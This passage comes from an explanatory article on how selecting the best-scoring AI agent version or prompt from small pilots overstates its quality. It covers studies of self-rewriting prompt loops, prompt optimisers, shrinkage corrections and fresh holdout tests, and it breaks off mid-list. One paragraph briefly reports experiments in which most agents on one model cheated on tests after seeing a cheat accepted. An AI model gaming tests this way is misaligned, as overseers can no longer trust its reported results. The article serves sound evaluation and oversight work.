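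An organisation can also withdraw an agent much faster than a drug. Lilly's larger trial took more than three years to show that olaratumab didn't help, while the refund company could take away its agent's permission to pay within minutes of finding a problem. It would still have to find the problem, and an agent that handles thousands of claims a day can pay many refunds wrongly before anyone checks a sample. That money may be hard to recover.

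## How much do AI systems fall short of the score that got them selected?

An AI system that gets the top score on a very small test can score 13 to 20 percentage points lower on new questions of the same kind. With a few hundred test questions, the drop is usually a few points. Researchers can score the system on hundreds of extra questions from the same source, so the average drop comes from the selection rather than harder conditions. This makes the figures easier to interpret than the results of drug trials, where luck and changed conditions both affected the second result.

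### Models that rewrite their own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied loops in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. The instructions start as a single sentence, such as "Classify the customer message." In each round, the model receives the current instructions and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a small selection set, which stays the same for all 20 rounds, and keeps the best version if it beats the current instructions.

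Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out questions that the loop never used for selection. The main experiment used two small Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. TREC involves sorting questions by the type of answer they seek, Banking77 involves sorting messages from bank customers into 77 categories, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points:

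| Task and model | Excess of final score over held-out accuracy, 16 questions | Same, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Each of the 16 selection questions is worth 6.25 points, so a version that gets two more right by luck scores 12.5 points higher. On TREC, the loops improved a lot, but by less than their selection scores indicated. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. Someone reading only the loop's own log would have seen steady improvement in both cases.

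### How a series of improvements can make a system worse

In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every proposed rewrite on the held-out questions, including those the loop rejected. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were better than the instructions they would have replaced, depending on the task and model. The average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to propose rewrites made little difference.

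When most proposals are harmful, a loop that keeps whatever scores better can gradually reduce real accuracy. Suppose every proposal is really 1 point worse than the current instructions, and the chance error in each comparison has a standard deviation of 5 points. A single proposal will then look better 42% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one of four proposals will look better in 89% of rounds, and the loop will accept the one with the highest score. Each accepted proposal will appear to raise accuracy by about 5 points on average, but will really lower it by 1. With a fresh selection set in each round, 20 rounds would produce about 18 apparent improvements and a real loss of about 18 points.

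Hu and Tang prove a general version of this result for fresh selection sets, and an exploratory analysis of single decisions supports it. When they drew 16 new questions for each decision, keeping the best-looking proposal lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average. Of the changes they accepted this way, 58% were harmful, though some by too little to distinguish from measurement error. With 128 questions, keeping the best-looking proposal raised accuracy by 0.50 points on average.

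Most real loops reuse their questions, which may slow the drift. The current instructions keep the lucky score that got them accepted, so a new version has to beat an inflated score to replace them. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. With 16 questions, the measured gain was too high by an average of 9.1 points for changes accepted in the first round and 5.2 points for changes that replaced an already selected version. The smaller overstatements still add up, because each accepted change starts from a score that is already too high.

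In one exploratory comparison on TREC, loops that drew 64 fresh questions every round accepted twice as many changes as loops that reused their questions, but their real gain was smaller, at 14.4 points compared with 21.3. This is weak evidence because each kind of loop was run only three times, but it suggests that drawing fresh questions every round doesn't automatically lead to better choices.

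A company could create such a loop without any automation. Suppose the refund company edits its agent's instructions every week, tests the new version on 200 fresh cases and keeps it if it has fewer incidents than the old one. After a year, the company could have a long list of apparent improvements and an agent that is no safer than the original. It could check for this by testing the original and current versions on the same new cases.

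### The predictions that failed

Hu and Tang wrote down five predictions before starting the main experiment. Only the first two received any support:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger selection sets lead to larger real gains | True on TREC for both models, but not on GSM8K |
| Larger selection sets reduce the excess of the final score over held-out accuracy | Statistically significant in three of four settings, narrowly missed on Banking77 |
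| Loops with 16 questions make the model worse on Banking77 | Not supported: accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error |
| A rule that judges each measured gain using results from an earlier pilot beats simply keeping the best | Not supported: it ended 2.1 points lower on average |
| A rule that picks the best version on half the questions, then requires it to win on the other half, beats simply keeping the best | Not supported: it ended 1.6 points lower on average |

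The third prediction was based on only three earlier runs, in which accuracy on Banking77 had fallen by 5.4 points. The loss did not recur in the eight new runs. The proof therefore establishes that downward drift can happen under its assumptions, but these loops did not clearly show it over a whole run.

The last two failures are about accuracy, and a company that cares about safety might interpret them differently. Hu and Tang also tried a strict rule that accepted a change only if it passed a standard significance test. With 16 questions, the rule accepted three changes in 32 runs, none of them harmful, but it missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on TREC. The loops that kept the best version accepted 69 changes, 19 of them harmful. The strict rule could still be the better one if a harmful change is much worse than a missed improvement.

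### Prompt optimisers

Developers often use a program called a prompt optimiser to search for better instructions. Hu and Tang tested two of them with newer Qwen models. GEPA asks a language model to reflect on failures and write new instructions, and returns the version with the best score on a validation set. MIPROv2 starts with a fixed set of proposed instructions and searches among them. The table compares the gain in validation score with the real gain on 600 held-out questions, averaged over five runs:

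| Optimiser and starting point | Task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, one sentence | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, strong instructions | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
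| GEPA, strong instructions | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The results from strong instructions are the most relevant to a company that already has a decent agent. There was little left to improve, so almost all of the reported gain with 16 questions was luck. The pattern was similar for loops that rewrote their own instructions, when they started from competent ones. With 16 questions, their reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while real accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by 0.2 on Banking77.

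A small validation set always exaggerated the gain, but it didn't always lead to a worse choice. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 questions as with 256, probably because scoring each version on fewer questions left more of its budget for trying new instructions. When Hu and Tang gave it a larger budget, it collected 91 versions with 16 questions and 9 with 256. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same proposals with either set, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain.

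GEPA's developers measured their published gains on separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on those gains. The problem arises when someone reports the validation score as the improvement.

Hu and Tang also used these results to test the theory of the optimizer's curse. For changes that the self-rewriting loops accepted in the first round with 16 questions, they predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points and observed 9.1. The prediction was off by several points for some combinations of task and model. For GEPA, the overstatement was up to 1.9 times as large as predicted. The formula treats the versions in GEPA's pool as new, but they had already survived earlier selection on the same questions. A company that has tuned its agent against one set of test cases for months should likewise expect the formula to give too small a correction.

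### Who tried more versions?

The same effect can distort a comparison between two developers. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a test of 500 questions on which every version of every system had the same true accuracy, about 60%. The best score was 1.5 points too high when a developer tried three versions and 4.0 points too high when a developer tried 50. A developer who tried 50 versions looked better than one who tried three in 94% of the simulations.

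Confidence intervals don't solve this. In another simulation with 50 equally good versions, Xu and colleagues put a standard 95% confidence interval around the best score. It contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time, and every interval that missed was too high. The intervals were wide enough, but they were centred on an inflated score.

Xu and colleagues propose a method called SIREN, which starts with a fixed shortlist of versions and a separate pool of questions. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, using one part to set each version's weight and the other to measure the weighted versions. In the simulation with up to 50 versions, its estimates were off by at most 0.4 points on average.

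With real models, the best version's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the SIREN benchmark on average, across eleven open-weight models answering maths and law questions. Most of that gap comes from how the benchmark is defined rather than from luck. SIREN's benchmark describes a random choice among the shortlisted versions that only slightly favours the better ones. A version with 30% accuracy gets only about 11% more weight than one with 20%. The benchmark is therefore close to the shortlist's average, which the best version should beat even without luck. Xu and colleagues found that the best score was only 0.22 points above the expected accuracy of the version it selected.

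The winner's curse can therefore be small in practice. But the refund company can't assume this if it buys an agent from a supplier that reports only its best result, so it should also ask how many versions the supplier tested and on how many cases.

### When the evaluation repeats the mistake

Extra test cases help only if the method of scoring them is sound. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines systems that decide which treatment, price or place is best for each person. Researchers usually can't observe what would have happened under a different decision, so they often predict the missing outcomes with a model. The system picks the decisions with the best predictions, and the researchers then use predictions again to estimate how much the system helped.

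Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in 43 US locations. In the simulation, a person's chance of finding work depends on the person and the location separately, and each location takes a fixed number of people. Swapping two people between locations therefore raises one person's chance by exactly as much as it lowers the other's, so no placement can beat a random one on average. The usual evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%, similar to the gains of 22% to 75% that researchers had published for real placement systems.

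The real systems may still be useful. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the research teams used a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes to establish that its system does improve employment. But the simulation shows that researchers can report a large gain from a system that produces none. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated the benefit of such decisions, 53 relied on predicted outcomes. In 35 of those, researchers used exactly the same model to choose the decisions and to evaluate them.

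A second model trained on separate data can repeat the first model's error. In an example adapted from Bastani and colleagues, a treatment's benefit rises steadily to 100 at 90% of the maximum dose and then falls to zero at the full dose. A straight line fitted to data on all doses predicts a benefit of 95 at the full dose, so the system chooses that dose, which has no benefit. A second straight line fitted to new data would predict almost the same benefit and appear to confirm the choice.

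The paper studies decision systems rather than AI agents, but a company could make the same mistake by using one AI grader both to choose a version and to retest it. A grader that misses duplicate refunds during selection will also miss them in the retest, no matter how many new cases the company uses.

### From accuracy to incidents

None of these studies measured incidents. The studies by Hu and Tang and by Xu and colleagues measured accuracy, mostly on questions with fixed answers, while Bastani and colleagues simulated employment. The language models were small by current standards. The largest had 27 billion parameters, and Hu and Tang used it only to write instructions.

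The mechanism should also apply to incidents, because it requires only a noisy measurement and a choice based on it, but the size of the effect won't carry over directly. A version with a true incident rate of 2% can't look 13 points safer than it is, since its measured rate can't go below zero. In the refund example, the average gap for the best of 20 versions was only 0.65 points, but that is more than 90% of the chosen version's true rate.

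An agent may also behave differently each time it attempts the same task. Hu and Tang didn't test agents, but they expect this extra noise to make the winner's curse larger if it affects each version separately and the real differences between versions stay the same.

### Choosing a model and choosing a version

The winner's curse matters less when the candidates are very different, and AI models can differ greatly in how often they break rules. For example, in Vaid's experiments, most agents running on one OpenAI model cheated after seeing a cheat accepted, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time.

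Suppose two models had true incident rates of 1% and 4% on the refund company's work. If the company piloted each on 200 cases, the worse model would match or beat the better one only about 3% of the time. If the company instead compared two versions of one model, with slightly different instructions and true rates of 1.8% and 2.2%, the worse version would match or beat the better one in about 46% of pilots.

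A pilot may therefore be fairly reliable for choosing between models, while choosing among versions of one model is mostly luck. This is an inference from separate results, because none of these studies compared the two kinds of choice. It also depends on how much the versions differ. Hu and Tang found that with 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the best rewrite's apparent advantage over the average rewrite was real, depending on the task and model. Vaid found that one sentence in the instructions could change how often agents cheated, so versions of one model can differ in ways that matter, even if many small edits make no difference.

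The refund company could use its 20 pilots to check whether the inference holds for its own agents. If the pilots tested four models, each with the same five sets of instructions, the company could combine the results for each model. Each model would then have 1,000 cases instead of 200, which would reduce the chance error from about 1 percentage point to about 0.4. The company could then choose a model with some confidence, even if it still couldn't tell which set of instructions was safest.

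## How far should a pilot result be discounted?

An organisation should move each pilot result towards the average of comparable agents, and further when the pilot is less reliable. Statisticians call this shrinkage. For the refund company, it turned a perfect record in 200 cases into an expected incident rate of 0.67%. That figure depends on the company's assumptions about its versions and is only an average, so it isn't enough to justify a permission.

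### Working out the discount

Smith and Winkler proposed this correction when they described the optimizer's curse. For a set of pilots, it has four steps:

1. Choose a comparison group of agents that are similar enough for one agent's result to be evidence about the others.
2. Estimate the group's average rate and how much the true rates really vary.
3. Compute the reliability of a pilot of that length.
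4. Move each measured rate towards the average, keeping only the reliable share of the difference.

The refund company doesn't know that its versions follow Beta(2, 98), but it can get close using the pilots themselves. Suppose the 20 versions had these numbers of incidents:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 13

That is 80 incidents in 4,000 cases, an average of 2%. The variance of the measured rates is 2.92 squared percentage points. If every version had a true rate of 2%, chance alone would produce a variance of 2% × 98% / 200, or 0.98 squared percentage points. The remaining 1.94 is an estimate of the variance of the true rates, so the reliability is 1.94 / 2.92, or about two-thirds. This approach is called empirical Bayes because the prior comes from the data.

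For counts, there is a more convenient version of the formula. If an agent has x incidents in n cases, its expected true rate is:

(a + x) / (a + b + n)

Here a and b are the two parameters of the Beta distribution, which act as imaginary incidents and clean cases added to every record. Their sum is the pilot length at which reliability would be one-half, about 100 cases here. An average incident rate of 2% then gives a = 2 and b = 98. The expected rate is 2/300, or 0.67%, for a version with no incidents and 15/300, or 5%, for the version with 13. The formula also works for pilots of different lengths.

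The choice of comparison group can change the expected rate a lot. Suppose five of the versions run on a newer model and average 0.8%, while the other 15 average 2.4%. If a + b is 100 in each case, a version on the newer model with a perfect record has an expected rate of 0.27% when compared with those five versions, but 0.67% when compared with all 20. The smaller group is more relevant, but five pilots are too few to estimate its average reliably. A company should choose the group before seeing the results, because otherwise it can pick whichever one makes its preferred version look best.

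### Can 20 pilots show how much the versions differ?

Twenty pilots give a fair estimate of the average but a poor one of the spread. If the versions follow Beta(2, 98), the estimated reliability could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. After a perfect record, the expected rate would then be 1.2% or 0.4%, respectively.

When pilots are short, the estimated real variance can be zero because chance variation hides the real differences. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* gives an example from nine small trials of clot-dissolving drugs. A common statistic put the share of variation due to real differences at 0%, but analysis with a fuller model showed differences between the trials. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't show that the versions are equally safe.

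Work by James and Stein in 1961 led to a rule for shrinking a set of results towards their own average. If there are at least four results, with normal errors of equal size, the rule lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. For the 20 refund versions, it gives a reliability of 0.70. But the rule can increase the expected error for an individual version, and a version that really is exceptional will usually look worse after shrinking than it is.

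Genetics researchers have the same problem on a much larger scale. They may test millions of DNA variants and then study the few that stand out, and *The projack* warns that the winner's curse can be extreme in this field. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes a correction based on work by the statistician Bradley Efron. It uses Tweedie's formula, in which values are in units of the chance error:

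expected true value = measured value + slope of the log density of all measured values at that point

If results become rare very quickly beyond some high value, the slope there is steeply negative and the discount is large. Calculating the discount doesn't require knowing the prior, because the density can be estimated from the measured results. When both the true values and the errors are normal, the answer is the same as with the reliability formula.

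Herbert Robbins published a similar formula for counts in 1956. For rare incidents, it predicts the average number of incidents that versions with perfect records will have in a second pilot of the same length, by dividing the number of versions that had one incident by the number that had none. In the refund example, that is 3/2, or 1.5 incidents in 200 cases, a rate of 0.75%. But if one of the two perfect versions had had one incident, the ratio would be 4/1 and the predicted rate 2%. Methods like these need hundreds of versions, so a company with 20 has to assume that their true incident rates follow a simple distribution, such as a Beta distribution.

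### How much does the prior matter?

The same perfect record can mean very different things under different priors, even if they all have an average of 2%:

| Prior | Standard deviation of true rates | Reliability at 200 cases | Expected true rate after a perfect record | Perfect records expected among 20 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(20, 980) | 0.4 points | 0.17 | 1.67% | 0.5 |
| Beta(2, 98) | 1.4 points | 0.67 | 0.67% | 2.2 |
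| Beta(0.2, 9.8) | 4.2 points | 0.95 | 0.10% | 10.8 |

Under Beta(20, 980), the versions are so similar that a perfect record is mostly luck. Under Beta(0.2, 9.8), most versions almost never fail and a few fail often, so 200 clean cases are strong evidence that a version isn't one of those few.

The company can check its assumption by comparing the number of perfect records it saw with the predictions in the last column. It saw two, as Beta(2, 98) predicts, whereas Beta(0.2, 9.8) predicts about 11. The check is crude, because two would also be unremarkable under Beta(4, 196), which predicts 1.2, or Beta(1, 49), which predicts 3.9. Yet these give different expected rates, 1% and 0.4% respectively.

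### Does the number of versions tried matter?

If the prior is correct, the company doesn't need a further correction for having picked the best of 20. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed this out in 1994, and it conflicts with the usual advice to correct for selection.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, simulated groups of ten drugs in which each measurement had a reliability of 0.2. Senn picked a drug at random from each of 500 groups, and the drug with the best result from each of another 500. The share of a drug's measured advantage that was real was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The same proportional discount was therefore right for both, though it took more from the winners in absolute terms because their measured advantages were larger.

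Senn explains that stating an exact prior means claiming to know the whole population of true values, as if from a huge number of perfectly measured drugs, so nine more noisy results add nothing.

If the prior is wrong, the number of candidates matters again. Suppose the refund company assumes Beta(2, 98), but every version really has a true rate of 2%:

| Versions tried | Average measured rate of the best | Average estimate after shrinkage | True rate |
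|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.43% | 0.95% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 0.72% | 2% |

The wrong prior does no harm on average with one version, but with 20, shrinkage removes only about a third of the overstatement because the company assumed that the versions differ more than they do. In a comment on Senn's *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), Dawid warned that picking a winner can greatly increase how much the conclusion depends on the prior.

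Senn suggests treating the group's average as uncertain too, so that the other results affect the estimate. In Senn's example, one drug measures 3 and the others average 1. With a fixed prior, the first drug's expected value is 2, however many others there are. If all the drugs are equally active but nobody knows how active, the first drug's expected value is 1.6 with one other drug and 1.01 with 99 others.

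However, no prior makes it safe to ignore repeated pilots of the same version. Suppose a supplier runs one version through ten pilots of 200 cases each, sees 40 incidents in total and shows the company only the pilot that had none. The company would estimate an incident rate of 0.67%. With all 2,000 cases, it would estimate 42/2,100, or 2%.

### When a perfect record is suspicious

A fixed proportional discount works badly if errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, because an extremely good result may then be more likely to come from a large error than from a good agent.

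Suppose the incident log breaks in 5% of pilots and records nothing. If a version has no recorded incidents, there is then a 33% chance that its log was broken, in which case the company has learned nothing about it and should expect the average rate of 2%. Averaging over both possibilities gives an expected rate of 1.1%. A version with one recorded incident must have had a working log, so its expected rate is still 1%. The version with one incident is therefore the better choice, but a fixed proportional discount would still rank it below the version with none.

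A longer pilot makes this worse. After 1,000 cases without an incident, the chance of a broken log would be 87% and the expected rate about 1.8%. The company can avoid the problem by planting a few known incidents in each pilot to check that the log records them.

Extreme differences between agents can also make a pilot result look more reliable than it is. If the version with 13 incidents had 60 instead, the estimated real variance would be much larger, reliability would rise to about 0.96, and the expected rate after a perfect record would fall from 0.67% to about 0.1%. But one terrible version shouldn't make the company more confident about the good ones. Hu and Tang saw a milder form of this problem in their language models, where a few rewrites of the instructions were catastrophic. The normal model then overstated reliability, and predictions based on the actual distribution of effects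 were about twice as accurate.

### How much better must a new version look?

Shrinkage can also tell a company when to replace an agent with an edited version. Let μ be the average true improvement from such edits, s the standard deviation of those improvements, and e the standard deviation of the chance error in the comparison. The expected true gain is μ + R × (measured gain − μ). It is positive only if the measured gain is greater than:

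−μe² / s²

If edits neither help nor harm on average, this threshold is zero and the company should keep whichever version does better. If most edits are harmful, μ is negative and the new version has to look clearly better. The threshold rises with the noise and falls when edits differ more in quality.

Suppose s is 0.5 points and the refund company compares the old and new versions on 200 fresh cases each, which makes e about 1.4 points. If the average edit raises the incident rate by 0.1 points, the new version's measured rate must be at least 0.8 points lower to justify the change. If the average edit raises it by 0.3 points, the threshold is 2.4 points, which is more than the old version's incident rate of about 2%, so hardly any result from such a short test could justify the change. With 2,000 cases for each version, this threshold would fall to 0.24 points.

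In Hu and Tang's pilot runs on one task, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction raised accuracy by 5.6 points on average, but later rewrites lowered it by 9.4. With 16 test questions and a typical chance error of about 8 points, the formula would accept a first rewrite that scored up to 5 points lower, but require later ones to score 12 points higher. Thresholds of this kind improved single decisions on fresh questions, mainly by accepting fewer changes, but didn't help over whole runs.

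### How drug developers do it

Drug companies use Phase II results to decide how many patients they need in Phase III. If they plan around an exaggerated effect, the Phase III trial will be too small to detect the real one. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* (Erdmann, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of discounting the effect before choosing the trial size: keeping a fixed share of it, such as 90%, or using the lower end of its confidence interval, one or two standard deviations below the estimate.

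These discounts can lead to very different trial sizes. Suppose a drug had a hazard ratio of 0.7 in a Phase II trial with 100 deaths. If the company took that result at face value, a standard Phase III trial would need to continue until about 330 patients had died. If it kept 90% of the effect (on a log scale), the planned hazard ratio would be 0.73 and the trial would need about 410 deaths. If it reduced the effect by one standard deviation, the ratio would be 0.85 and the trial would need about 1,700 deaths. Reducing the effect by two standard deviations would leave no benefit.

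Erdmann and colleagues then calculated the most profitable discount for a hypothetical cancer drug, under various assumptions about its likely effect and the money it could earn. The best share of the observed effect to keep was between 65% and 80%, so the 90% rule was too optimistic in every case. Discounting generally gave better expected results than using the observed effect unchanged, but no single discount was best for every programme.

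Even these discounts can be far too small for a weak drug. In the cancer trials that Liang and colleagues compared, a drug with a true hazard ratio of 0.9 would typically have shown a ratio of 0.66 in Phase II. Keeping 65% of that effect gives 0.76, which still greatly overstates the drug's benefit.

A fixed percentage is even less useful for incident rates. If a company adds 50% to every measured rate as a precaution, a rate of zero stays zero. Shrinkage works better because it adds the imaginary incidents before calculating the rate, and it discounts short pilots more.

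### Errors that all the candidates share

Shrinkage can correct only errors that differ between candidates. Hu and Tang applied it to 151 runs in which a model had rewritten its own instructions using 16 test questions. They estimated reliability from the candidates' own results and shrank every accepted gain accordingly. This removed most of the overstatement on average, but the remaining error for individual combinations of task and model ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

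The paper attributes this to an error that all the rewrites shared. Each rewrite was compared with the same current instructions on the same 16 questions. If those instructions happened to do badly on those questions, every rewrite looked better by the same amount. This error didn't show up in the differences between the rewrites, so the reliability estimate couldn't account for it.

The refund company would have the same problem if it piloted all 20 versions in one quiet week. Shrinkage would move each result towards an average that was itself too low, and the company would need results from other weeks to correct this.

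### What if nobody knows the right prior?

A company deploying a new kind of agent may have no comparable agents to learn from. Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, raises this problem more generally in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith uses David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that depends on something people usually don't have. Bayesian correction of the optimizer's curse is simple with a good prior, but Smith argues that for most charitable projects the data needed to form one don't exist. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't solve this, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".

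Smith offers no replacement formula, but recommends being sceptical of any single model, favouring options that look good under several, and choosing projects whose results people can observe.

In a forum discussion of the post, one critic argued that people can always specify a prior, and that the curse affects every method of choosing. For example, someone who picks the option that looks good under the most models will tend to overestimate how many models really favour it. The critic added that Bayesian methods distinguish well-founded probabilities from vague ones, because new evidence changes the vague ones more easily. Smith answered that a prior can be very hard to defend, and that it may be impossible to reliably quantify how well-founded it is.

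The critic is right that a company can't avoid choosing a prior. If it takes the pilot's result at face value, it is in effect assuming a reliability of 1, which is usually the least defensible choice. But Smith is right that the calculation can make a guess look like a measurement. An expected rate of 0.67% sounds precise, but equally reasonable priors give 0.4% or 1%.

The company should therefore repeat the calculation with several plausible priors and see whether its decision changes. If it can accept an expected rate of at most 0.3%, a perfect record is not enough under any prior that fits its pilots reasonably well. If it can accept 0.8%, the decision depends on the prior, and the company needs more cases. After 1,000 clean cases, Beta(1, 49) and Beta(4, 196) give 0.1% and 0.3%, both below the 0.8% limit.

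Smith also accepts that Bayesian correction may be an excellent solution for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of the outcomes. A company that regularly pilots agents can collect both by recording every pilot result next to the same agent's later incident rate. Eventually, it will have a prior based on its own experience.

### Should the decision rest on the average?

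The shrunken rate is the right figure for budgeting for wrong refunds. It is less suited to deciding whether to grant a permission, because the agent may turn out to be much worse than the average.

Under a Beta(2, 98) prior, a version with a perfect record in 200 cases has an expected rate of 0.67%, but a one-in-five chance of a true rate above 1% and a one-in-20 chance of one above 1.6%. If a rate above 1% would do serious damage, the company shouldn't accept a 20% chance of it just because the average looks fine. Promoting a dangerous agent can cause irreversible harm, whereas holding back a safe one only wastes some of the reviewers' time.

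The company should therefore use a cautious upper bound, such as the rate that the agent has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The company would need about 370 clean cases to get this bound below 1%, and about 850 to get it below 0.5%.

An upper bound also separates agents with the same expected incident rate. A version with four incidents in 800 cases has an expected rate of 0.67%, the same as the one with none in 200. But its upper bound is 1.2% instead of 1.6%, because the longer pilot leaves less uncertainty about the true rate. A cautious company should therefore prefer the version with four incidents to the one with none.

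The upper bound still depends on the prior. After 200 clean cases, it is 2.3% under Beta(20, 980) and 0.5% under Beta(0.2, 9.8). A company that can't defend any prior can use the bound of about 3%, which corrects for having tried 20 versions and requires no assumption about how much they differ. Like the others, this bound applies only to the conditions of the pilot.

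## Does a fresh test after selection remove the bias?

A fresh test removes the bias that comes from choosing the version that performed best, as long as the organisation uses cases that played no part in the choice and accepts whatever the test shows. The result can still be far off by chance. The test also only measures the chosen version and doesn't make it safer.

### Select, freeze, measure once

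The procedure has three steps:

1. Pilot the candidates on one set of cases and choose a version.
2. Freeze that version, including its model, instructions and tools, and write down what counts as an incident and what result would be good enough.
3. Run it once on a holdout, a set of cases kept out of the selection, and use that result as the estimate.

In the pilot, the luck that lowered a version's measured rate also made the company more likely to choose it. On new cases, the chance error is unrelated to that choice, so it averages zero. This holds however many versions the company tried and however much they differ, so a fresh test, unlike shrinkage, needs no assumption about the spread of true rates.

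After its perfect pilot, the refund company's chosen version has a 36% chance of no incidents in 200 fresh cases, a 29% chance of one, a 17% chance of two and an 18% chance of three or more, so the fresh test will probably look worse than the pilot.

Selection bias can return if the company promotes the version only when it passes the fresh test. Suppose passing requires a second perfect record. Versions that pass have a measured rate of zero in both tests, but their expected true rate is 2/500, or 0.4%. The fresh result is unbiased across all versions that take the test but too low for those that pass, so the company still has to adjust it upward.

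The holdout also has to be new in content. After their experiments, Hu and Tang found that 12 questions in one of their held-out sets also appeared word for word in the pool they had used to draw selection questions. Removing them didn't change the conclusions, but overlap could distort the results of a small holdout more. The refund company should check that its fresh cases don't involve the same delayed delivery or customers as the pilot. Even then, a fresh test under the old conditions can't reveal risks that appear only with wider permissions.

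### How precise is a fresh test?

Hu and Tang measured what a small fresh test adds when a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. They compared the original instructions with the current ones on questions that had played no part in selection. The table covers 151 runs that used 16 questions for selection and had an average real gain of 6.2 points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and chance.

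| How the gain was estimated | Average bias, in points | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own selection score | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| 16 unused questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The test with 64 questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error by almost two-thirds. It needed 128 evaluations, about a tenth of the number the loop had used for selection. But the typical error was still 5.7 points, almost as large as the average gain, so a single test often couldn't show whether the instructions had improved much. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

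An unbiased test can be less accurate than a biased one. For loops that had selected on 256 questions, the loop's own score was 1.8 points too high on average, with a typical error of 4.7 points. A fresh test with 64 questions had no noticeable bias, but its typical error was 6.7 points. A different result from a much shorter retest is therefore not enough reason for a company to discard the result of a long pilot.

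For the refund agent, the chance error in 200 fresh cases is about 0.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the expected rate of 0.67%. Reducing it to 0.2 points would take about 1,650 cases.

If the total number of cases is fixed, a holdout also makes the choice slightly worse. Suppose the company can review 4,000 cases. If it pilots all 20 versions on 200 cases each, the chosen version will have an average true rate of 0.70%. If it pilots them on 150 each and keeps 1,000 for a fresh test of the winner, that average rises to 0.81% because the shorter pilots are noisier, but the company gets an unbiased estimate with a chance error of about 0.3 percentage points. That is probably a good trade if it must decide whether the agent is safe enough, but a bad one if it only wants the safest of the 20.

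### How reuse spoils a holdout

A holdout stops being fresh once its results influence which version the company uses. Suppose every version has a true incident rate of 1%, and the company promotes the first one that completes the 200 holdout cases without an incident. A single version has a 13% chance of passing. If ten versions take the test and their errors are unrelated, there is a 76% chance that at least one passes. The company would then be selecting a version for its luck on the holdout, just as it did in the pilot.

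Reuse also lets developers tailor an agent to the test. If someone reads the failed cases and adds an instruction for each, the next version may pass without handling other claims any better. This can happen even if nobody sees the cases, because each score gives some information about which edits suit that set.

Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis. Hu and Tang cite two 2015 papers, one by Dwork and colleagues and one by Blum and Hardt, for methods that limit the error from reusing a holdout.

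*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) explains why the usual remedies are poorly suited to self-improving agents. A larger test set only delays the problem if the agent keeps making comparisons. A standard correction for multiple tests requires knowing in advance how many there will be, and can become so strict that it rejects real improvements. New cases for every round would work, but many developers lack a steady supply of cases with known answers.

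The refund company can get fresh test cases more easily because new claims arrive every day, though someone has to check the agent's decision on each one. It should still count how many versions it tests. If it tests ten versions, each on its own 200 new cases, and promotes the first to pass, the chance that at least one passes is again 76%.

### A test that allows repeated looks

Companies often want to check results as they come in so that they can stop early, but with an ordinary significance test, this greatly increases the risk of a false conclusion. Such a test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. A 5% threshold is meant for a single look at the data. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking the p-value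 will eventually find a "significant" result even when there is no difference.

Anytime-valid tests keep their guarantee however often someone looks. ZayxShawn's PACE is a simple example for deciding whether to replace an agent's instructions with an edited version:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same cases.
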